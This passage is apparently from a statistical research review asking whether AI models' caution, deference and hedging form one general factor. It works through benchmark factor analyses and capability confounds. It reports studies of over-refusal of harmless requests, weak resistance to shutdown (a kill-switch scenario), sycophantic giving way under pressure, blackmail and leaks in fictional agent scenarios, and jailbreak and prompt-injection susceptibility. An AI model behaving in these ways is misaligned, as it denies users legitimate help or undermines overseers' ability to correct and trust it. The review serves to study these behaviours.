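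Averaging each model's scores on each behaviour gives a table of 24 models by 37 behaviours. Of the 666 correlations between behaviours, 95.3% were positive, and the average was 0.54. The first principal component explained 60.2% of the variance and the second 7.8%. The first eigenvalue was 22.28, far above the 95th percentile for random data (5.34), and no other eigenvalue exceeded its threshold. Petrova and Burden conclude that alignment is a unified construct, much like the general factor in human intelligence. They suggest that a model's overall score might predict its behaviour in untested situations.

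These figures are less independent than they look. If all 37 behaviours correlated at exactly 0.54, the first component would already explain about 55% of the variance. The researchers also cite a Cronbach's alpha of 0.978. Alpha measures the consistency of a total score, and for standardised scores it depends only on the number of indicators k and their average correlation r:

α = k r / (1 + (k − 1) r)

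The formula for alpha gives 0.98 for 37 behaviours with an average correlation of 0.54, so alpha adds no information beyond the average correlation. With this many behaviours, even an average correlation of 0.2 would give an alpha of 0.90.

Some of the behaviours also overlap by definition. The list contains "deception", "strategic deception" and "deception resistance", as well as "privacy" and "privacy protection". Four of the five highest correlations, all between 0.92 and 0.94, are among deception, strategic deception, manipulation resistance and boundary erosion (giving in to requests that gradually get worse). Near-duplicates like these enlarge the first component.

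With only 24 models, it is also hard to tell whether the 37 behaviours share a second factor. Parallel analysis compared the second eigenvalue, about 2.9, with random data that had all 37 units of variance. But the first component had already accounted for 22.28 of those units, which is the shadowing problem described earlier. Noise in the remaining 14.72 units would have a largest eigenvalue of very roughly 2.5 to 3, so the second component is borderline.

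Bias in the single AI judge is unlikely to explain the whole factor. To produce an average correlation of 0.54 on its own, the bias would have to account for 54% of the variance in every behaviour, which seems too much. A smaller bias could still have inflated the correlations.

Every score measures good conduct, and the factor also partly reflects general capability, which is a more basic problem for the assistant-style hypothesis. The table shows the behaviours closest to caution and deference.

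| Behaviour | A high score means that the model | Loading | In terms of the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful system prompts | Rejects malicious instructions from the operator | 0.87 | More caution, less deference |
| Harmful content | Refuses harmful requests | 0.66 | More caution |
| Tool-use safety | Uses tools safely | 0.58 | More caution |
| Sycophancy | Resists agreeing just to please | 0.89 | Less deference |
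| Corrigibility | Accepts valid corrections | 0.47 | More deference |
| Instruction hierarchy | Gives the right instructions priority | 0.43 | More deference to the operator |

Multiplying the loadings gives the correlations that a single factor would predict. Refusing harmful content should correlate at about −0.59 with giving in to user pressure and at about 0.31 with accepting valid corrections. Component loadings overstate the size of these correlations, but the opposite signs are a problem for any general factor of deference, because models in these data that accept corrections more readily tend to give in to pressure less.

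Self-preservation was the only behaviour with a negative loading, at −0.11. In Petrova and Burden's published example, a user asks whether the model would want its kill switch removed, and a model earns the top score by supporting keeping it. A high score therefore means little self-preservation, and the negative loading means that models with better conduct overall were slightly less willing to accept being shut down. Petrova and Burden interpret it the opposite way, as meaning that better-behaved models are less inclined to preserve themselves. The loading may well be due to chance, because with 24 models a correlation of −0.11 has a 95% interval from about −0.49 to 0.30.

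### Three factors in eight safety benchmarks

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used a much larger sample, putting 5,255 questions and requests from eight existing benchmarks to 192 models, which ranged from one billion to about a trillion parameters. They used item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing, to turn each model's passes and failures on a benchmark into one score that accounts for the difficulty of each item. They then ran the factor analysis on the eight scores of the 134 models with complete data.

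One factor explained 47% of the variance and fitted badly, with an RMSEA of 0.32. Two factors explained 69%, but the CFI was only 0.88. Three factors explained 77% with a CFI of 0.97, and the researchers chose this solution. The high CFI is weaker evidence of good fit than it appears, because a three-factor model of eight benchmarks has only 7 degrees of freedom, which leaves little room for misfit. The RMSEA did not reach the usual standard with any number of factors.

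| Factor | Benchmarks | Correlation with refusal strictness |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB and, in the opposite direction, OR-Bench-Hard | |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | 0.01 |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | 0.65 |

HarmBench and SORRY-Bench contain harmful requests, and AHB tests whether models still refuse when such requests are written in an unusual literary style. OR-Bench-Hard contains harmless requests that look harmful.

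The names of the other two factors are harder to justify. Do-Not-Answer contains requests that a model should refuse, so "truthfulness" describes only one of the two benchmarks in its factor. AdvBench is also a set of plainly harmful requests and has no special connection to context. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues acknowledge that the names summarise the loadings and that nobody has validated them.

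Although the refusal strictness and truthfulness factors have a correlation of only 0.01, scores on AHB and TruthfulQA correlate at −0.56. Models that resisted stylistic tricks tended to give fewer truthful answers. If AHB measured only strictness and TruthfulQA measured only truthfulness, their scores would be almost uncorrelated, so at least one of the benchmarks must depend on both factors.

The researchers were still unsure whether there are two factors or three after analysing 5,055 separate items instead of benchmark scores. They fitted statistical models with one to four dimensions and checked how well each predicted the answers of chat models left out of the fitting. The log-likelihood, a measure of predictive accuracy, improved by 14,718 with the second dimension, 6,794 with the third and 2,286 with the fourth, but a criterion that penalises extra parameters was best with two. One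 dimension did clearly worse than two on both measures, so the evidence against a single factor is much stronger than the evidence for a third.

Contextual harm is the most doubtful of the three factors. Its two benchmarks are scored by searching for set phrases, and it has a correlation of 0.65 with refusal strictness, so it could simply be refusal strictness as measured by that search.

### Refusal and over-refusal

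OR-Bench-Hard's opposite loading is probably the most useful result for studying caution. It reflects the strong correlation between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones (0.67 to 0.77 when refusals are counted on every test).

The sign of that correlation was not a foregone conclusion. Suppose that each model has a general readiness to refuse, c, and a separate skill at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, d. Readiness raises refusals of both kinds, while skill raises refusals of harmful requests and lowers refusals of harmless ones:

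refusals of harmful requests = c + d

refusals of harmless requests = c − d

If readiness and skill are unrelated across models, the two refusal rates correlate at

(V_c − V_d) / (V_c + V_d)

where V_c and V_d are the variances of readiness and skill. If models differed mainly in skill, the correlation would be negative. A correlation of 0.67 requires readiness to vary about five times as much as skill, and a correlation of 0.77 requires nearly eight times as much. On this simple model, most of the difference between chat models on these tests lies in how willing they are to refuse at all.

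HarmBench and SORRY-Bench reward refusing harmful requests, while OR-Bench-Hard rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful. The average correlation among the three is −0.18 when a high score means good conduct on every test, and 0.78 when a high score always means more refusals. This is good evidence that caution is at least a group factor, since a preference for good conduct can't explain why models that refuse more on one kind of test also tend to refuse more on the other. An average safety score can therefore mislead, because a model that refuses indiscriminately can raise its first two scores and lower only the third.

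The strength of the link may depend on the sample. Alibaba supplied 36 of the 192 models. The sample also includes Llama Guard 4, a classifier for unsafe text and not really a chat model, and several models fine-tuned for role-play. Refitting without such models, and without each developer's models in turn, would show how much the correlation depends on them.

Petrova and Burden's 37 behaviours don't include over-refusal. Their judge could mark down an unhelpful answer, but their data can't distinguish models that recognise harmful requests from models that refuse a lot.

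### Whether refusal is a single tendency

A general factor behind caution, deference and hedging would be hard to interpret if refusal were several unrelated habits. Two teams directly examined whether refusal is one habit or several, and they reached opposite conclusions.

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, used 315 harmful requests from the MultiJail set, each in ten languages. The requests cover 18 kinds of harm, including theft, weapons and self-harm. Each of 61 test-takers answered every request ten times in each language, giving 1.9 million answers. The first eigenvalue was 7.37 times the second, and the researchers had decided to treat the data as one-dimensional if this ratio was above 3. They concluded that models refuse different kinds of harm through a shared mechanism. On a second set of requests, XSafety, the ratio was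 3.31, which they call borderline.

Once a single dimension had explained as much as it could, the remaining correlations averaged 0.027 between prompts about the same kind of harm and 0.004 between prompts about different kinds. Both are far below the conventional warning level of 0.2, so there is little sign that models have separate tendencies for each kind of harm.

The 61 entries tested are only 16 models, each run at up to four settings for the randomness of its output. Changing the setting moved a model's estimated safety by about 0.04 on average, while different models with nearly the same rate of unsafe answers differed by about 0.47. The extra settings therefore add very little information about how models differ.

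One model family, Grok, may also dominate the result. Some versions of Grok gave unsafe answers up to 28.1% of the time, while no model from the other four families exceeded 11.8%. If a few models do badly on every topic, scores on all the topics will correlate, even if the remaining models show no common pattern. Repeating the factor analysis without Grok would show how much of the first factor remains.

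Zhang and colleagues see support for their conclusion in earlier work, which found that a single direction in a language model's internal activity controls refusal. But that finding is about how one model refuses, while a factor describes differences between models. Every developer could train the same internal mechanism and still link it to different topics. A model that refuses questions about drugs would then be no more likely than others to refuse questions about hacking.

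The opposing result comes from an audit of HarmBench. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) used data from HELM Safety, a public leaderboard run at Stanford. Three of its four sets of harmful requests were too easy to be useful, with average pass rates between 92% and 94%. The fourth, HarmBench, had a pass rate of 67%, so the team analysed 81 models' results on 398 of its requests.

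Of these requests, 199 are direct, 99 are contextual (they come with a longer scenario) and 100 ask for copyrighted text. The researchers hid a fifth of the results, fitted several models to the rest and measured how well each predicted the hidden part. They repeated this with five different splits. In the table, a lower log-loss is better, and the last column converts it to the typical probability that the model gave to the correct result.

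| Statistical model | Log-loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| One dimension, items differ only in difficulty | 0.330 | 72% |
| One dimension, items also differ in how sharply they separate models | 0.470 | 63% |
| One dimension, with a minimum pass rate for each item as well | 0.322 | 72% |
| Three dimensions: direct, contextual and copyright | 0.258 | 77% |
| Seven dimensions, one for each topic | 0.255 | 77% |

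The three-dimensional model beat the best one-dimensional model in every split. A seven-dimensional model did slightly better than the three-dimensional one, but Stewart and colleagues preferred three dimensions because that model was nearly as accurate with far fewer parameters. They claim that one dimension is too few, but not that three is the true number.

Copyright accounts for much of the separation between the factors. The direct and contextual factors correlate at 0.785, while copyright correlates at 0.451 with the direct factor and 0.603 with the contextual one. Stewart and colleagues offer a sensible explanation: whether a model reproduces a protected text depends largely on whether it memorised that text in training. A model that can't recite a song will therefore pass the test even if it has no tendency to refuse.

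With the copyright items removed, a two-dimensional model still predicted slightly better than a one-dimensional one in all five splits (0.278 against 0.293). But the one-dimensional model was the kind that had done worst on the full data. A version with minimum pass rates might have predicted as well as the two-dimensional model, so the evidence for separating direct from contextual refusals is fairly weak.

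OpenAI and Anthropic models with the same overall refusal score still differed on 13 of the 398 items. When Stewart and colleagues instead matched the models on a separate score for each form of request, the models differed on only one item. This fits the idea that a single score mixes different tendencies. But the separate scores come from the same items, so matching on them may have hidden real differences between the developers' models.

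The two teams' conclusions conflict more than their data do. The correlations among the three HarmBench factors have eigenvalues of about 2.24, 0.57 and 0.19. The first is 3.9 times the second, enough to pass Zhang and colleagues' test. That ratio measures how much larger the first dimension is than the next, whereas the other team predicted hidden results to check whether the smaller dimensions contain anything real. A strong general tendency to refuse, with smaller and narrower differences, would satisfy both teams' criteria. MultiJail also has no copyright category, so it lacks the items that were most clearly separate from the rest in HarmBench.

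Researchers testing the assistant-style hypothesis can therefore reasonably treat refusal as one tendency if their tests leave out copyright. They should still use several kinds of harmful request, because a factor based on a single kind may not represent refusal in general.

### Six factors in the records of agents

Zhao and colleagues analysed existing records of 80 models working as agents on tasks such as fixing software and handling customer requests. After filtering for reliable features, they ran factor analyses on 31 features of the agents' actions and 48 features of their wording. Two factors explained 78% of the variance in the action features, and four explained 71% in the wording features.

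| Factor | A high-scoring model | Share of variance in its own set |
|---|---|---|
| Planful | States what it will do next at almost every step | 43% |
| Deliberate | Analyses what it has just observed before acting | 35% |
| Talkative | Writes full sentences instead of terse notes | 28% |
| Responsible | Uses words such as "we", "you" and "please" | 19% |
| Energetic | Narrates its own checking, with cheerful interjections | 17% |
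| Absolutist | Uses many negations and words such as "never" and "all" | 7% |

Deliberate is only superficially similar to caution, because an agent could analyse every step at length and then delete the wrong database. There is also little evidence about refusals in the records, because the researchers dropped runs with fewer than five steps. This would have excluded any agent that refused a task at the outset.

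The Responsible factor is not a measure of deference, although polite words load 0.83 on it. "Clout", the word-counting software's score for language that conveys status and confidence, loads even higher, at 0.92. An agent can also say "please" and "we" without giving up its own judgment, and none of the features records whether an agent changed its mind because a user objected.

Hedging comes closest to being represented, although not by a single factor. Words of certainty load −0.61 on Responsible, −0.33 on Energetic and −0.25 on Absolutist. All-or-none words load 0.74 on Absolutist, so even certainty and absolute language have opposite signs on that factor. The most direct measure of hedging would be the software's count of tentative words such as "maybe" and "perhaps", but that count is not among the 48 features that passed the filter. Contreras found a similar pattern in self-reports,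 where the hedging items were spread over four factors.

Analysing actions and words separately probably hid at least one connection between them. In the published scores, Planful and Responsible correlate at about −0.5, so agents that plan more openly tend to use less polite and inclusive language. Newer models are more planful (a correlation of 0.42 with release date) and less responsible (−0.68). These two trends alone would produce a correlation of about −0.29 between the factors. A joint analysis might therefore have found a factor that separates older, more talkative models from newer ones that state a plan and then act on it.

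Zhao and colleagues also compared their factors with the models' answers to a standard personality questionnaire. They picked out four factors that each seemed to match a questionnaire trait, but the largest correlation among these pairs was only 0.20 in size and had the wrong sign. This is further evidence that factors in self-reports and in behaviour describe different things.

### Why the studies disagree

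The number of factors found depends heavily on which behaviours a study includes. Most of the 37 behaviours in the study by Petrova and Burden involve firmness, such as resisting a pushy user, a malicious prompt or a temptation to deceive, so a firm model would do well on nearly all of them. Firmness helps less with accepting corrections, which has a lower loading. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues included a benchmark on which refusing is a mistake and one on factual accuracy, so their results could depart from a single factor in more ways.

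The teams also relied on different kinds of evidence. Petrova and Burden, and Zhang and colleagues, relied mainly on the size of the first eigenvalue, while Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, and Stewart and colleagues, checked whether one dimension fitted the data or predicted hidden results. The second approach is a better test of whether there is a single factor, because the first eigenvalue can be large even when there are several. Petrova and Burden had too few models to use it. Zhao and colleagues' factor count isn't comparable with the others because they counted habits of planning and word choice that no safety benchmark measures.

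| Study | Models analysed | Factors reported | Caution | Deference | Hedging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petrova and Burden | 24 | 1 | Yes, scored as good conduct | Yes, scored as good conduct | No |
| Fonseca Rivera and colleagues | 134 | 3, or at least 2 | Yes, including over-refusal | No | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | 16, at 61 settings | 1 | Refusal of harmful requests only | No | No |
| Stewart and colleagues | 81 | More than 1 | Refusal of harmful requests only | No | No |
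| Zhao and colleagues | 80 | 6 | No | No | Indirectly, through words of certainty |

None of the five teams measured all three behaviours: refusing, agreeing with users and hedging. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured truthfulness, but this is not a substitute for hedging, because a model can be truthful by stating a correct answer plainly. Contreras's questionnaire has items on all three behaviours, but the answers are self-reports and don't match what the models do.

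The design proposed earlier has 27 correlations between behaviours. Eighteen involve a test of hedging, and these studies don't directly estimate any of them. The other nine are between caution and deference. Only Petrova and Burden have data on that relationship, and the sign of the correlation in their data depends on whether deference means giving in to pressure or accepting a valid correction.

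## Removing the effect of general capability

A general factor in behaviour may simply separate strong models from weak ones. Stronger models tend to be newer and larger and to have had more post-training. They also understand test scenarios better. In Petrova and Burden's scenario about someone else's Google account, for example, a weak model may help because it doesn't see where the user's questions are leading, while a strong model does and refuses. If scores on many tests depend on this kind of understanding, they will correlate even among models trained to refuse the same things.

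A weak model can also look cautious. AgentHarm gives AI agents harmful tasks and measures how much of each task they complete, so a failed attempt counts as safe. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models on AgentHarm and two other safety tests. Llama 3.1 8B had the best AgentHarm score, 0.89 out of 1, but the second-lowest score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. When judging records of other agents at work, it labelled 96% of the harmless ones unsafe. Its good AgentHarm score could therefore reflect excessive caution, incompetence or both.

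### The general factor in capability tests

Researchers have looked for a general factor of capability for several years. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell, Hao and colleagues analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three correlated factors, which they interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling (predicting the next token). A later analysis of 591 models, cited in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found one general factor that explained about 66% of the variance.

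*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found an even stronger factor in 156 models' scores on 10 widely used benchmarks. The factor explained 75% of the variance, every benchmark loaded above 0.76 on it, and parallel analysis retained no other factors.

Part of this factor reflects progress over time. If a sample covers several years, the later models will be better at nearly everything, so all the tests will correlate. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports that the first component explained 90% of the variance in 19 models' scores on five benchmarks. Release date alone accounted for 47% to 72% of the variance in each benchmark. With this trend removed, the first component still explained 77%, and all ten correlations between benchmarks remained positive.

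The same study also analysed four successive periods separately, using four benchmarks. The first component explained 79%, 92%, 80% and 64% of the variance, which the study interprets as growing specialisation since reasoning models arrived in late 2024. But the last period has only four models, and random scores for four models on four benchmarks would give a first component that explains about 60% on average. The fall from 92% to 80% is better supported, but those periods have only eight and seven models.

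Capability is also not quite one-dimensional. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies component analysis to the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 39 benchmarks into one score. The first component captured about half the variance. The second was borderline by parallel analysis and was higher for models that are good at agent tasks but weaker at vision and the hardest mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on the second component were all versions of Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

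Adjusting for a single capability score cannot remove a difference between developers that lies on a second dimension. Anthropic's models rank near the top of Petrova and Burden's conduct scores. A behavioural factor could therefore remain after adjustment for overall capability and still mostly separate Claude models from the rest. Epoch AI leaves open whether a single ability produces the first component or whether it appears because developers work on all abilities at once.

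### How far safety scores follow capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) introduced the standard check for whether a safety benchmark mostly measures general capability. They gave each of 26 chat models a capability score, the first principal component of its results on 12 capability benchmarks, and correlated that score with the models' results on safety benchmarks. About half of the safety benchmarks largely tracked capability. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting capability gains as progress in safety.

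| Benchmark | Correlation with capability | More capable models |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | 0.82 | Recognised everyday moral considerations more often |
| TruthfulQA | 0.81 | Avoided common misconceptions more often |
| MT-Bench | 0.79 | Gave answers that an AI judge preferred |
| Sycophancy | −0.67 | Repeated the user's preferred answer more often |
| Three kinds of jailbreak | −0.28 to −0.43 | Gave in to harmful requests more often |

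For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.68 on average, so TruthfulQA measured capability as well as many tests designed to do so. The truthfulness factor that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found probably reflects capability in part, since TruthfulQA is one of its two benchmarks. If so, that factor's correlation of 0.01 with refusal strictness is mild evidence that strictness is not just capability.

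In Ren and colleagues' data, differences in capability could obscure an assistant-style factor. More capable models were more sycophantic, and so more deferential, but they resisted jailbreaks less well, and so were less cautious. If nothing else connected caution and deference, the correlation between them would be the product of their correlations with capability. That product is between −0.19 and −0.29, depending on the jailbreak. Ignoring capability could therefore hide a positive relation between the two behaviours as easily as it could create a false one.

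These relations have since changed. Petrova and Burden found a correlation of 0.72 between their factor of good conduct and the Epoch Capabilities Index across the 19 models with scores on both, so the two share about 52% of their variance. Resistance to sycophancy loads 0.89 on that factor. Together, these figures imply a correlation of at least 0.32 between resistance to sycophancy and capability, so the more capable models in this newer sample tended to be less sycophantic. Developers may have begun training against sycophancy, or the tests may differ too much to compare, since one measures agreement with a stated preference and the other measures giving way under pressure.

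Petrova and Burden point out that capability leaves nearly half the variance in their factor unexplained. However, with 19 independent models, the 95% interval for the correlation between capability and the factor runs from about 0.39 to 0.88, so the shared variance could be anywhere from 16% to 78%. The unexplained part also includes measurement error and differences between developers.

Wang and colleagues repeated the check with models released in 2024 and 2025. They measured capability as the average of GPQA and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic and professional subjects. Resistance to jailbreaks correlated with capability at 0.08 in 21 models and 0.34 in an expanded set of 41. Avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios correlated with capability at −0.44 in 21 models and −0.16 in 40. The differences between the smaller and larger sets are within sampling error,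 but neither behaviour followed capability closely.

Small samples can make this check very unreliable. In the same study, the share of harmless agent records that a model recognised as harmless correlated with MMLU at 0.85 in the first nine models but at 0.16 in 20 models. The correlation also depends on how the test is scored. A different score from the same test, which also rewards catching unsafe records, correlated with MMLU at 0.76 in those 20 models. No published figure for the link between capability and behaviour is safe to reuse, so each study has to measure capability in its own models.

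### Partial correlation

The simplest adjustment is a partial correlation, which estimates how two behaviours would correlate among models of equal capability. Suppose that refusing harmful requests and hedging on forecasts correlate at 0.54, and each correlates at 0.60 with capability. If capability were the only link, the two behaviours would correlate at 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.36, which leaves 0.18 unexplained. Capability accounts for 36% of the variance in each behaviour, so 64% remains after adjustment. The partial correlation is therefore 0.18 / 0.64 = 0.28.

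In general, for behaviours x and y and capability c,

r_xy·c = (r_xy − r_xc r_yc) / √[(1 − r_xc²)(1 − r_yc²)]

Regressing each behaviour on capability and correlating the residuals, the parts that capability doesn't predict, gives the same result. To adjust a whole factor analysis, a researcher regresses every indicator on capability and factors the residuals. If all the indicators had the correlations in this example, the general factor would remain but weaken, with loadings falling from √0.54 = 0.73 to √0.28 = 0.53.

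The same calculation can roughly estimate how adjusting for capability would change Petrova and Burden's factor. Their 37 behaviours correlate at 0.54 on average, which implies a typical loading of about 0.73. The factor correlates with capability at 0.72, so if capability is related to the behaviours only through the factor, a typical behaviour correlates with capability at 0.73 × 0.72 = 0.53. The average correlation between behaviours after adjusting for capability would then be about 0.36, so capability alone probably does not explain the factor.

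A partial correlation of 0.28 is hard to distinguish from zero with few models. With 24 independent models, its 95% confidence interval would be about −0.15 to 0.62, and it would take about 50 models for a correlation of that size to be statistically significant.

Adjusting for a noisy measure of capability causes a different problem, because it removes too little of capability's effect. If the capability score in the example had a reliability of 0.70, its correlations with the two behaviours would drop from 0.60 to 0.50, and the partial correlation would be 0.39 instead of 0.28. Adjusting for a narrow measure also removes too little. MMLU and GPQA test mostly knowledge and scientific reasoning, and a model could do well on both yet fail to notice where a long conversation is heading.

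Wang and colleagues used ranks instead of raw scores so that a few extreme models could not dominate the results. They adjusted for capability and then correlated three safety scores with two outcomes from separate tests. High scores always mean safer or better conduct.

| Safety score | Resisting jailbreaks | Avoiding blackmail and leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Not completing harmful tasks (AgentHarm) | 0.72 | 0.13 |
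| Ignoring instructions planted in tool results (InjecAgent) | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| Recognising harmless records as harmless (R-Judge) | −0.11 | 0.37 |

Only the correlation of 0.72 is clearly above zero, with an interval of 0.17 to 0.97 when the researchers resampled whole developers. It is between two tests of compliance with harmful requests, so it supports a group factor of caution rather than anything broader. The other five correlations average 0.18, which is compatible with a weak general factor of good conduct or with no such factor. None of these tests measures hedging or deference to a user's opinion.

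### Capability tests in the same model

A researcher can also include several capability tests in the factor analysis and specify two uncorrelated factors, one for capability and one for behaviour. The capability tests load only on the capability factor, while the behavioural tests load on both. In the worked example, each behaviour would load 0.60 on the capability factor and √0.18 = 0.42 on the behavioural factor. These loadings reproduce the original correlation, since their squares sum to 0.36 + 0.18 = 0.54.

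Unlike a partial correlation, the factor model separates what the capability tests share from the noise in each one. With at least three tests, it can estimate how strongly capability affects each behaviour without noise in the tests weakening the estimate. But it has more loadings to estimate, which is a serious problem with only a few dozen chat models.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) took a similar approach to model size. Kearns analysed 19 reasoning tasks from the Open LLM Leaderboard and first found a dominant factor that accounted for 72% of the variance the factors explained. Larger models scored higher on this factor, and Kearns considered it largely a proxy for size. In a revised statistical model where size influenced the factors directly, the two largest factors accounted for 41% and 36%.

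The dominant factor in the revised model seems to have split because Kearns converted the scores, rather than because the model included size. The conversion corrects for guessing and stretches out differences near the top and bottom of the scale. A version with converted scores but without size gave almost the same result, with 41% and 37%. Removing the trend with size directly from the original scores weakened the correlations between tasks, from an average of 0.64 to 0.48, but as a group they remained fairly strong.

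The same thing could happen with behaviour, since refusal rates are also bounded between 0% and 100%. A researcher who converts the scores and adjusts for capability should make each change separately to see which one matters.

### Comparing models of equal capability

In matching, the researcher compares models with similar capability scores and checks whether their behaviours still differ and still correlate. This method does not assume that capability has a linear effect. Size and scientific knowledge do not determine how far a model goes with a harmful task. Five of the models that Wang and colleagues compared had GPQA scores between 46.7% and 50.3%, but their AgentHarm scores ranged from 0.39 for Llama 3.3 to 0.78 for Llama 3.1, both of which have 70 billion parameters.

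*PropensityBench* (2025) found a similar contrast using the LMArena rating, which comes from people's votes between pairs of answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet both had high ratings, but Gemini was among the least safe models tested and Claude was safer than most models rated above it. Across all models, safety and rating correlated at only about 0.10. But the rating is an imperfect measure of capability. People may vote against refusals, so matching models on rating could also partly match them on caution.

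Matched comparisons show that models of similar capability behave differently, but not why. In Wang and colleagues' larger sample, after adjustment for capability, the developer accounted for roughly a third of the remaining variation in avoiding blackmail and leaks, and for over half of the remaining variation in resisting jailbreaks. Among models from the same developer, capability had no consistent relation to either behaviour. A factor that remains after matching for capability may therefore still reflect company policy.

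Matching also discards most of the data. Five models are far too few for a factor analysis, and widening the band to include more models brings back differences in capability. Matching works best as a check on an analysis of the full sample.

### Removing too much

Adjusting for capability can also remove the effect the researcher is looking for. Post-training is meant to improve scores on mathematics, coding and instruction following, and also teaches models when to refuse. If it raises both capability scores and caution, a capability score partly measures how much post-training a model received.

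The worked example shows how serious this can be. The correlation of 0.54 between the behaviours, and their correlations of 0.60 with capability, fit two very different explanations:

| | Capability affects behaviour | Post-training affects everything |
|---|---|---|
| Cause of the link with capability | Stronger models understand the tests better | Post-training raises capability scores and both behaviours |
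| Correlation due to capability | 0.36 | 0 |
| Correlation due to other causes | 0.18 | 0.54, all from post-training |
| Partial correlation | 0.28 | 0.28 |

The second explanation works if the amount of post-training correlates at 0.73 with each behaviour and at 0.82 with capability. These values reproduce the correlation between the two behaviours (0.73 × 0.73 ≈ 0.54) and the correlation of each behaviour with capability (0.73 × 0.82 ≈ 0.60). Capability then has no effect on behaviour, but adjusting for it still cuts the correlation between the behaviours from 0.54 to 0.28. The more closely capability scores follow post-training, the more of post-training's real effect the adjustment removes. Both explanations fit the three correlations, so these correlations are not enough to tell which is right.

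Some evidence suggests that post-training changes capability scores. In Burnell and colleagues' sample, instruction-tuned models scored higher on the reasoning factor (a correlation of 0.44) and lower on the language-modelling factor (−0.50). Adjusting for either factor could remove part of post-training's effect on behaviour. This applies even to the negatively correlated factor, because the formula for the adjusted correlation multiplies capability's correlations with the two behaviours, and the product of two negative numbers is positive.

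It is therefore better to adjust for something that post-training cannot change, such as the base model's benchmark scores or pre-training compute. Ren and colleagues estimated pre-training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. It correlated with the sycophancy score at −0.67, the same as capability did. This adjustment doesn't account for capability gained after pre-training, including a better understanding of the test scenarios. It is also mostly limited to open models, because many companies don't publish the figures it requires.

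Researchers can report the factor unadjusted, adjusted for pre-training, and adjusted for the finished model's capability. If it appears in all three results, it probably reflects more than capability. If it disappears only after the last adjustment, it could reflect either better understanding or post-training itself. To distinguish between these, researchers need models that share a base model but differ in post-training.

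## Testing whether a factor tracks post-training

To test whether more post-training raises a model's score on the general factor, a researcher needs to quantify how much post-training each model has had, but every available measure leaves out something important.

### Measuring the amount of post-training

The simplest measure only separates base models from chat models, so it can't explain why chat models differ from one another. It also assumes that base models have had no assistant training, which is often untrue. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) tracked across training how readily OLMo-3 7B gave way to users. This tendency rose sharply during mid-training, when instruction data first entered the mix, so the base model already had it.

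Counting post-training stages gives a slightly finer measure, with 1 for supervised fine-tuning, 2 for preference training and 3 for reinforcement learning. But the stages are different kinds of training, and the count misses effects that a model acquires indirectly from other models. *Don't Blame The Preferences* points out that frontier models wrote a sizable part of the fine-tuning data in open recipes. Those models had already been through preference training, so a model that has only imitated their answers may have acquired some of the same effects.

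The number of training examples can be a badly misleading measure of how much post-training changes a model. Han (2026), in *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, trained a model to write shorter and plainer answers. The first attempt used 2,992 examples and barely changed the model, because the example answers closely resembled what it already wrote. The second used 519 examples with a clearly different style. The median answer length fell from at least 1,329 characters to 152, and the share of answers with bullet points fell from 97% to under 1%. The amount of compute can mislead in the same way, since a long run on familiar material may teach the model very little.

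Researchers can instead measure how far training moved a model from its base, for example by comparing the probabilities that the two give to the same text. In a related approach, *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) gives base and post-trained models the same opening text and measures how closely their continuations match a large body of human writing word for word. Such measures capture the effect of training and not just the input, but they don't show which way the model changed, so a model that learned to refuse everything could be as far from its base as one that learned to refuse nothing.

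Outsiders can rarely compute these measures for closed models because developers seldom release the base model, the intermediate checkpoints or the size of the training sets. Most of the evidence therefore comes from a few open families such as OLMo, Tülu and SmolLM.

A more basic problem is that "more post-training" may mean different training rather than more of the same training. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) show this with OLMo-3 7B in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. After supervised fine-tuning, the model dropped a correct answer under pushback about 12% of the time. The rate rose to 35% after preference training on pairs of answers, in which a large Qwen model wrote the preferred answer and a small one wrote the rejected answer. When the researchers swapped the labels, so that the small model's answers were preferred,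 the rate fell to 0.6% instead. Both versions had the same number of training stages and used the same pairs, so nobody could have predicted the opposite results by counting stages or pairs.

### Comparing checkpoints within a lineage

Comparisons between lineages are weak evidence about post-training, because a model with more of it may also be newer or larger, or come from a developer with stricter policies. Checkpoints from one lineage share a base model and usually a developer. The following regression uses only the differences within lineages:

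y_jit = a_ji + b_j D_it + e_jit

Here y_jit is the score of checkpoint t in lineage i on indicator j, and D_it is the amount of post-training the checkpoint has had. The intercept a_ji gives each lineage its own starting level. The slope b_j is the average change in the indicator per unit of post-training, and e_jit is the remaining error. A researcher can also use factor scores instead of a single indicator.

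An invented example shows why the intercepts matter. One developer's checkpoints have had 1, 2 and 3 units of post-training and score 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8 on caution. A second developer's checkpoints have had 4, 5 and 6 units and score 2.0, 1.9 and 1.8. A single line fitted to all six points rises by 0.23 per unit, but fitting a separate intercept for each lineage gives a slope of −0.10. The single line rises because the second developer makes more cautious models and trains them for longer, even though post-training lowers caution in both lineages.

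Replacing D with a separate term for each stage often makes sense because the stages differ in kind. The researcher can then see whether preference training and reinforcement learning push a behaviour in the same direction. Adjusting for the finished model's capability would be a mistake, since it could remove part of the effect of post-training.

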